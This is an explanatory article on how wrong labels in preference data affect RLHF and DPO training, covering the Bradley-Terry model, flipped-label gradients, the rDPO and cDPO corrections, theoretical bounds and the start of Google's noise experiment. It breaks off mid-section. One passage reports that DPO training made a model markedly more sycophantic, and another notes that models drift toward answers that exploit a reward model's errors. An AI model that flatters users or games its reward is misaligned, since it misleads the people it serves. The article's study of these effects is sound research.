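# How noise in preference data affects RLHF and DPO

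## How models are trained on preferences, and what counts as noise

In preference training, developers give a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. This stage follows pretraining on large amounts of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Developers use it to teach qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as helpfulness or a sensible refusal. Some of the marks are wrong, and researchers' estimates of how much these errors degrade the finished model range from a few percentage points to about thirty for the standard methods.

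Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt, a chosen answer (the one the label marks as better) and a rejected answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the pairs to fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same objective as RLHF, so the two methods share most of their mathematics, including the part that determines how a wrong label affects training.

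### From comparisons to scores

Both methods start from an assumption about how labels arise, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

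The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that a labeller prefers the first. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, even a careful labeller sometimes picks the worse answer, and does so more often when the rewards are close.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public preference datasets. Chosen answers averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers was similar, at about 5 and 4 points.

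To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, developers adjust its parameters $\phi$ until the observed labels become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, that amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.05. If it has them 3 points apart in the wrong order, the loss is 3.05. Nothing in the formula separates a label that is wrong from a label that is merely surprising.

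### PPO, the reference model and β

In the second half of RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Left to itself this process would drift towards odd text on which the reward model happens to give high scores, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it saw in training. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which preference training starts:

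$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. In practice PPO maximises the score $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, so an answer that has become much more likely than it was under the reference model needs a higher reward to reach the same score.

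The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the best model approaches the reference model (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*). A low $\beta$ therefore gives the labels, including wrong ones, more influence over the result.

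### The DPO loss

DPO comes from solving that objective on paper. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises it is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

that is, the reference model with good answers scaled up and bad ones scaled down. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It sums over every possible answer, so computing it is hopelessly expensive. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

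$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

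Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ takes the place of the reward model's score, and the loss is otherwise the same as before. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely than under the reference model, and negative for answers it has made less likely.

### One pair with its label flipped

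Suppose the prompt asks which planet is closest to the Sun. One answer is Mercury, the other Venus, and a correct label marks Mercury as chosen. The direction in which DPO moves the model follows from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

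Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the label is flipped, $y_w$ and $y_l$ swap, so each step makes Venus more likely and Mercury less likely.

The sigmoid in front sets the size of the step, and it can give a flipped label a larger step than a correct one. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5 whichever way the label points. Later, the model may have learned from other pairs that factual answers are preferred, and its implicit reward for Mercury may be 2 points higher than for Venus. A correct label then gets a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, since the model already has the order right and has little left to learn. The flipped label gets $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, more than seven times as much. Rafailov and colleagues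 kept this weighting because a naive version without it could make the model degenerate into poor text, but when a label is wrong, the weighting concentrates training on the mistake.

The weight on a flipped pair starts at 0.5 and never exceeds 1, so its effect on the model can at most double during training. In most datasets, correctly labeled pairs also outnumber flipped ones. The point where their opposing effects balance depends on the share of flipped pairs.

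The reward-model loss in RLHF has the same weighting, so a flipped pair similarly distorts the reward model's scores. PPO then trains the language model on its own new answers, using scores from the reward model, which learned from all the pairs, instead of the labels themselves.

### Where preference pairs come from today

The later stages of training now use both preference data and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance by running code against tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the research institute Ai2 on its open models, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after SFT, 74.1 after all three stages, and 71.9 after SFT and RLVR without DPO. These scores come from single runs, so the two-point difference between training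 with and without DPO is a rough estimate.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage that reuses existing preference pairs for 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a far weaker relative with 0.6 billion parameters. No annotator compared the two answers, so a label is wrong when the smaller model's answer was better.

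RLHF is also still used, mostly near the end of the pipeline. Chang and colleagues run it as the last of eight stages because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a test suite. They collect no new human labels and take every score from an existing open reward model. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA still collects new preference data. It used this data in training a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, and then distilled that teacher into the final model together with specialists in reasoning, agentic tasks and vision.

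### Four things that go by the name of noise

Researchers define noise in different ways, and the definition affects the numbers they report. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) count a label as noisy when it contradicts a gold reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat preferences that a labeller draws from a Bradley-Terry type of model as true, and count a label as noisy only if it is later reversed.

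When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, a Bradley-Terry labeller, which behaves exactly as DPO assumes, picks the worse answer 27% of the time. That is 27% noise under the definition that uses the gold reward model, and none under the other. The two definitions differ by a similar amount on real prompts. One of the simulated labellers that Gao and colleagues built follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with an adjustable parameter that controls how random its choices are. The settings they list imply that the plain formula, with this parameter at 1, would give between 20% and 25% noise on summaries of Reddit posts and between 25% and 30% on assistant dialogues, as measured against the gold reward model.

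The flip rate, written $\varepsilon$, is most clearly defined as the share of pairs in which the worse answer is labeled as preferred. At 50%, the labels carry no information. But this definition assumes that one answer is worse, which is true for only some of what people call noise.

The simplest kind of noise is a slip, where an annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button and would correct the label on a second look. The pair has a correct label, and the error has little to do with the pair's content. Experimenters simulate slips by randomly flipping labels, with the same probability for every pair.

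In a close call, the two answers are about equally good, so chance decides the label and a second look might go either way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another NVIDIA report, uses HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in which annotators rate each comparison from −3 to 3. Removing the pairs rated 0, "similar", left about 36,000, so annotators called roughly one pair in ten a tie. In a dataset that forces a choice, the labels for those pairs would be random. Even if one answer is very slightly better, the accurate way to record such a pair is as a probability near one half, and neither label is much of a mistake.

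Sometimes annotators disagree even though each is quite sure. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of such disagreements from two datasets and traced many of them to answer length, formatting, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. The same person would give the same answer if asked again, but someone else might not. No single label is correct in these cases, so a majority vote yields the most common preference, and the outvoted annotator has made no error. The taxonomy of disagreement in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

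Adding annotators doesn't correct a systematic bias, because they all lean the same way for a reason unrelated to quality. The standard example is a preference for longer answers. Once someone names the standard, such as factual accuracy, a correct label exists, but more votes only reinforce the wrong one. Biases and close calls both produce patterned errors, whose probability depends on the pair. Simulations capture biases poorly. Gao and colleagues imitate a reward model's misjudgements by adding an independent random error to each answer's score, whereas a real reward model that overrates one long answer will probably overrate the next.

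Preference data can bias a model even when the labels are correct, and a flip rate does not measure this kind of bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training on pairs that set a stronger model's answer against a weaker one's produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge. The stronger model's answer is usually better, as labeled, but the two answers also differ in ways other than quality, and DPO trains on those differences too.

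Figures for noise in real datasets, commonly 20% to 40%, are rates of disagreement and do not separate these cases. Injected noise consists of flips that an experimenter adds to this pre-existing noise at a known rate.

### How researchers measure the damage

Most studies report a win rate: the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to an opponent's. Gao and colleagues write it as

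$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{test}}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{test}}} \mathbb{1}\big[r^*(x, y_{\pi_\theta}) > r^*(x, y_{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}})\big],$$

which counts the test prompts on which the trained model's answer gets the higher reward and divides by their number. The opponent is the model before preference training and the judge is the gold reward model, so 50% means that preference training achieved nothing.

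A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, the judge and the prompts. Suppose a model beats a weak opponent on 95% of prompts, and a damaged version of it wins on 90%. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the same damage would lower the win rate from 50% to 32% against an opponent as good as the undamaged model, a drop of 18 points instead of 5. The judge matters as much, since one that favors long answers will overlook the harm from labels that also favor them. The prompts matter too. One checkpoint of Rufus-Air scored 83.06% on the hard prompts of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2 and 38.56% on its creative-writing prompts.

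Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. They also compute this for DPO, using the implicit reward. Errors in the test labels distort the result. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of 80%, and one that is right on 90% of pairs has a measured accuracy of 74%.

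To isolate the effect of noise, an experimenter compares a model trained on flipped labels with a clean-label model, the same model trained in the same way without injected flips. The difference between their percentage scores can be stated in percentage points or as a per cent of the starting value. For example, Chang and colleagues' final RLHF stage raised the win rate on hard prompts from 83.06% to 89.05%, a gain of 6 percentage points, or 7 per cent. On creative writing, the win rate rose from 38.56% to 52.97%, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 37 per cent. The same distinction applies to noise rates. If 40% of a dataset's labels are wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise brings the rate to 50%, where the labels carry no information about preferences, while adding 10 per cent more noise brings it to 44%.

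## What theory predicts when labels are flipped

A random flip is equally likely for every pair, which makes its effect easy to calculate. Suppose a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $p$, and each label then has a probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping. The dataset favours $y_1$ if the labeller chose $y_1$ and the label stayed as it was, or if the labeller chose $y_2$ and the label flipped:

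$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips multiply the preferred answer's lead by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.8 at 10% flips, 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. The lead disappears at 50%, but at any lower rate the preferred answer stays ahead, so with enough labels for each pair, one could still work out which answer people prefer.

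*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the same factor more briefly by writing the Bradley-Terry probability as $(1 \pm \tanh(\Delta/2))/2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Flipping a label changes only the sign of the tanh term, so averaging over flips multiplies that term by $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1-2\varepsilon$.

The factors multiply when a dataset already contains random flips. If 25% of the labels are already wrong and the experimenter flips 20% of all labels at random, the combined factor is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That corresponds to a flip rate of 35%, not 45%, because some of the new flips correct old errors.

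### How flips cap the margin

Reward models and DPO fit the log-odds of a preference, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal the difference in reward between the two answers. Flips shrink large log-odds more than small ones. The table shows the effect on a pair for which 90% of unflipped labels favour the better answer. Its last column gives the highest log-odds any pair can have at each flip rate.

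| Flip rate | Labels for the better answer | Log-odds | Highest possible log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | no limit |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.20 |

With unlimited data, plain DPO learns these smaller values. The margin, $m$, is the difference in implicit reward between two answers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) sets the derivative of the expected loss to zero and finds that the best margin is $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the preference probability in the observed labels. Under random flips, $q$ is $p'$.

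The cap comes from the weights in DPO's gradient. Take 100 pairs like the one with Mercury and Venus, where a margin of 2 gave a correct label a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88, and suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped. The 80 correct labels push towards Mercury with a total weight of about 10, and the 20 flipped ones push towards Venus with a total weight of about 18. Training therefore reduces the margin, even though four labels in five are right. The two pushes balance when

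$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 1.39 at 20% flips.

Without flips, a pair on which all labels agree has no finite best margin, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Training can therefore move the model arbitrarily far from the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Flips give such a pair a finite best margin, which limits how far the pair can push the model. For pairs whose answers are close in quality, flips multiply the log-odds by almost exactly $1-2\varepsilon$. Since the best model depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. For the pair in the table, the equivalent multipliers are 2.1 and 6.8.

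The effect of this restraint depends on the original $\beta$. If a model can give only two answers and the reference model gives each half the time, then after training on unlimited data the model gives the better answer with probability $\sigma(\text{log-odds}/\beta)$. For the pair in the table and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that probability is almost 100% without flips, still above 99.9% at 20% flips, 96% at 40% and 83% at 45%. With $\beta = 1$, it falls from 90% without flips to 74% at 20% flips and 58% at 40%.

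Unlimited data here means many labels for the same pair, or for pairs that the model treats alike. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model fits the label more closely, whether or not the label is correct. The cap therefore arises only because similar pairs affect the same parameters, and it disappears to the extent that the model memorises individual pairs.

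### The data cost of flips

With finite data, chance errors also matter. If each label for the better answer counts as +1 and each label for the worse one as −1, the average over $n$ labels is $(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$, plus a random error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the answers are close in quality. Flips shrink the first term but not the random error. A developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to restore the original ratio between the two: 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

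The multiplier is higher for clear preferences. When 20% of labels are flipped, estimating $p$ equally well for a pair with $p = 0.9$ takes 5.9 times as many labels as it would with clean labels, because clean labels for that pair vary so little. However, the number of clean labels required for such a pair is small to begin with.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for a corrected version of DPO, which they call robust DPO, or rDPO.

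### Deriving rDPO

Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair whose labelled order has margin $m$. If the label pointed the other way, the loss would be $L(-m)$. rDPO combines the two in a loss $a\,L(m) + b\,L(-m)$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen so that flips cancel out on average. Suppose the correct order has margin $m$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the combined loss is $a\,L(m) + b\,L(-m)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is flipped and the loss is $a\,L(-m) + b\,L(m)$. The average equals the clean loss $L(m)$ if

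$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b = 0.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This makes the loss unbiased, meaning that for any fixed model, the loss averaged over random flips equals the model's loss on clean labels.

An older alternative, label smoothing, treats every label as probably right and possibly wrong. Eric Mitchell named the DPO version conservative DPO, or cDPO:

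$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m).$$

The formulas look alike, but they change DPO in opposite directions. Because $L(-m) = L(m) + m$, they simplify to

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(m) = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m, \qquad L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}(m) = L(m) + \varepsilon\, m.$$

rDPO rewards a larger margin in the labelled direction and cDPO penalises it. In the gradient, rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair, and cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$. The next table works this out for Mercury and Venus at 20% flips, again with a margin of 2. The last column averages over correct and flipped labels, with a positive number for a push towards Mercury.

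| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.12 | none present | 0.12 |
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

rDPO gives a flipped label more weight than plain DPO does, so each individual mistake does more harm. It also gives the more numerous correct labels more weight, and the average push comes out the same as on clean labels.

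cDPO doesn't undo the effect of flips, and with unlimited data it adds to it. For the pair with $p = 0.9$, 20% flips lower the observed probability to 0.74, and smoothing applies the same formula again, which gives 0.64. The log-odds drop from 2.20 to 1.05 under plain DPO and to 0.59 under cDPO. What cDPO offers instead is protection against memorising. Its weight reaches zero at a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ on every single pair, including one that the dataset labels only once.

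Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on the exact negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)]$. They object to both losses because neither equals the clean loss when averaged over the label flips. The objection is weaker for the exact negative log-likelihood because it already accounts for the flips. With unlimited data, this loss is minimized at the true log-odds, unlike cDPO.

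The correction that makes rDPO's loss unbiased also makes it vary widely from pair to pair. At 40% flips and a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair contributes a loss of −3.87 and a flipped one a loss of 6.13. These average to the clean loss of 0.13, but only over a large number of pairs. In a small dataset, the share of flips among similar pairs will often differ from 40%, and rDPO magnifies the effect of that difference on the loss.

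### What the rDPO bound covers

The clearest form of the bound is for log-linear policies, models in which training adjusts only a set of weights on fixed features of the answer. This corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a language model. With $k$ weights and $n$ preference pairs, the distance between the learned weights $\hat\theta$ and the best ones $\theta^*$ is, with high probability,

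$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{s\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can take for the margins in question. If the reference model's answers cover the feature space well, the shortfall in average reward has a bound of the same form. Keeping that bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the data. If 10,000 clean pairs were enough, rDPO would need about 28,000 pairs at 20% flips, 250,000 at 40% and a million at 45%.

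These figures compare two upper bounds, and the actual errors may be well below both. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove, so the simple scaling holds only for log-linear policies.

The proof also assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. A wrong guess brings the bias back, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. If the assumed rate is $e$, rDPO fits a preference probability of $(p'-e)/(1-2e)$. With $p = 0.9$ and 20% flips, assuming 10% gives 0.80, which corrects only part of the bias. Assuming 30% gives 1.10, which is not a valid probability. The loss then has no minimum, so training keeps widening the margin. Experimental results differ on how much rDPO improves on plain DPO.

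For plain DPO, the method most developers use, the theorem gives a bound only when there are no flips. More data would reduce plain DPO's random error, but not the shrinkage of the log-odds. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ therefore measures how many times more data a corrected loss needs to recover the clean optimum, not how much worse plain DPO becomes.

### Plain DPO after a limited number of steps

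*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses uncorrected DPO and two related losses on flipped labels. Im and Li study early training, reasoning that developers usually stop after a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting.

In their model, prompts fall into two groups, and the preferred answer is one token in the first group and a different token in the second, as when a language model has to agree or disagree with statements. The network represents each prompt as a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and each group clusters around its own average direction. Training changes only the last layer. Error is the share of new pairs that the trained network ranks wrongly, or one minus reward accuracy.

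All pairs start with the same weight, so the first step moves the last layer along the difference between two averages, one over the prompts with the first label and one over the prompts with the second. On average, random flips multiply the length of this difference by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave its direction unchanged. The model's ranking of a new pair depends only on that direction. Chance differences between prompts turn it slightly, by an amount that depends on the number of pairs $N$, and ranking gets worse once the shortened difference is no longer large compared with this random error. The theorem holds only while the direction stays close to where it started, before flipped pairs gain much extra weight.

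Under these assumptions, the error stays below a constant times $\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$ as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tightly each group clusters. With more pairs, the permitted flip rate moves closer to 50%. Read the other way round, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. So the factor from the rDPO bound also appears for plain DPO, but as the cost of ranking answers correctly, which is an easier task than recovering the exact log-odds. Im and Li prove a similar result for hesitant labellers, who err more often when two answers are close.

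Their other result is that accuracy falls nearly linearly as the flip rate approaches 50%. Reversing every label reverses every prediction of the trained model, so the expected error at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ equals one minus the expected error at $1-\varepsilon$. The expected error is therefore exactly 50% at $\varepsilon = 50\%$, and its curve has no curvature there.

The main theorem can't give numerical predictions for real training because its formal version requires more than 26 billion preference pairs. The half-angle between the two average directions must have a cosine below 1/5, so its tangent must be above $\sqrt{24}$. Another condition limits the tangent to $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so $\log N$ must be greater than 24. The symmetry result needs neither condition.

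Im and Li find the predicted shape with ordinary amounts of data. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 examples, accuracy withstood higher flip rates when there were more examples or tighter clusters. They also trained all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of statements about an AI system's behaviour, one about willingness to make acausal trades and the other about a desire to remove safety precautions. The average representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second, and accuracy withstood more flips on the first. Both tests measure how well a model ranks very short answers, not the quality of the text it writes.

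### When the right ranking is enough

A model can also improve without learning the size of each preference. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a reward rank-preserving if it ranks any two answers of unequal quality correctly. They prove that the best model for such a reward has a higher average true reward than the reference model, for any positive $\beta$. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, not all equally good, and a reference model that gives each answer a nonzero probability.

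For DPO, the argument takes one line. Let $w(y) = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r^*, w).$$

If the implicit reward ranks answers correctly, $w$ is larger for better answers, so the covariance is positive. However, the theorem only compares the trained model with the reference model, so a model can lose nearly all the benefit of preference training and still satisfy it.

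Nor does the theorem guarantee that DPO will learn a rank-preserving reward from flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues prove that for symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. Flips turn such a loss into

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K,$$

and scaling a loss or adding a constant doesn't move its minimum. DPO's logistic loss is not symmetric. Flips change its optimum, and because they compress large differences more than small ones, they can even change the ranking of answers that the dataset never compares directly.

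Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and a dataset compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 20% of labels flipped and unlimited labels, the fitted difference between A and D is 1.36 instead of 5. The differences between B and C and between C and D are each 0.99 instead of 2, which puts B 1.97 above D. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, although most labels for each compared pair are still correct. Enough direct comparisons between A and B would counteract this.

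The last of their results concerns one-sided noise. Suppose labels flip at a rate $\varepsilon_p$ when the first answer of a pair is better and at a different rate $\varepsilon_n$ when the second is. If the first answer is better in a share $\pi_p$ of the pairs, the expected loss equals that under symmetric noise with the flip rate

$$\varepsilon = \pi_p\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi_p)\,\varepsilon_n.$$

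Label noise that depends on whether the first or second answer is better can be treated as symmetric noise, because swapping the two answers along with their label leaves the loss unchanged. After swapping the answers in a random half of the pairs, the first answer is better half the time and both orders have the same average error rate. In an example from the paper, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs. Those labels never flip, but half of the labels on the other 20% do, so the equivalent symmetric rate is 10%.

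Swapping the answers works for a bias towards whichever answer appears first on the screen, since position has nothing to do with content. The result is less secure for the broader case Nishimori and colleagues have in mind, where annotators favour GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality, because the proof equalises only the average error rates. If half the labels are wrong whenever the older model's answer is better, swapping doesn't spread those errors over other pairs. A language model that can recognise GPT-4's style could learn to prefer it, and the average error rate of 10% would understate the damage. Nishimori and colleagues list errors that depend on the pair as a limitation of their analysis.

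### The predicted curve

These results suggest that when labels are flipped at random, performance declines slowly at first and steeply as the flip rate nears 50%. The accuracy of majority voting follows the same pattern and is easy to compute. The table below gives the chance that the majority of 5 or of 101 labels is right when each label, before any flipping, favours the better answer with probability 0.9. Majority voting is a crude approximation of a model that learns a preference from several similar pairs.

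| Flip rate | Majority of 5 labels | Majority of 101 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 100% |
| 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% | 100% |
| 40% | 65% | 95% |
| 45% | 57% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 101 labels, flipping 30% of them barely changes accuracy, and nearly all of the drop comes between 40% and 50%. With 5 labels, flipping 30% lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points. In preference training, accuracy should likewise start to fall steeply at a higher flip rate when the data contain many similar pairs and when better answers are easy to tell from worse ones. A low $\beta$ also raises that rate, provided there is enough data to keep the ranking right. Repeated passes over the same pairs should lower it, because the model starts to memorise flipped labels.

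## The Google experiment behind the most quoted figure

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at Google Research made the first systematic measurement of this curve by training a small language model with DPO at noise rates from 5% to 50%. Their abstract is the source of the often repeated claim that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but their full results support it only at the high-noise end of the curve.

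### Labels with a known error rate

Human preference data contain an unknown number of wrong labels, so an experimenter who flips 10% of the labels doesn't know how many are wrong afterwards. Gao and colleagues avoided this by having a model produce all the labels. They ran the same procedure on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying as an assistant in a dialogue (Anthropic-Helpful).

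1. They trained a gold reward model on the task's human preference pairs. It was a T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and from then on its scores counted as the truth.
2. They fine-tuned a T5-Large, from the same family but with only 770 million parameters, on example answers. This gave them the starting model.
3. The starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs.
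4. A simulated labeller marked one answer in each pair as better and made mistakes at a chosen rate.
5. They trained the starting model on these pairs with DPO, at $\beta = 0.5$.
6. The trained model and the starting model answered held-out prompts, and the gold reward model picked the winner.

The researchers repeated the experiments 5 to 10 times with different random seeds and computed 95% confidence intervals. The training sets contain 93,000 entries for summaries and about 160,000 for dialogues. If every entry supplied a prompt, DPO trained on roughly 370,000 summary pairs and 640,000 dialogue pairs. With that much data, chance errors should stay small until the flip rate is close to 50%.

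In this design, the stated noise rate is the total noise rate. The gold reward model was trained on imperfect human labels and must have picked up some of their errors, but those errors don't count as noise here because the same model also provides the evaluation scores.

### Three sources of error

Gao and colleagues simulated three labellers. The random one flips every pair with the same probability, which they set to the target rate.

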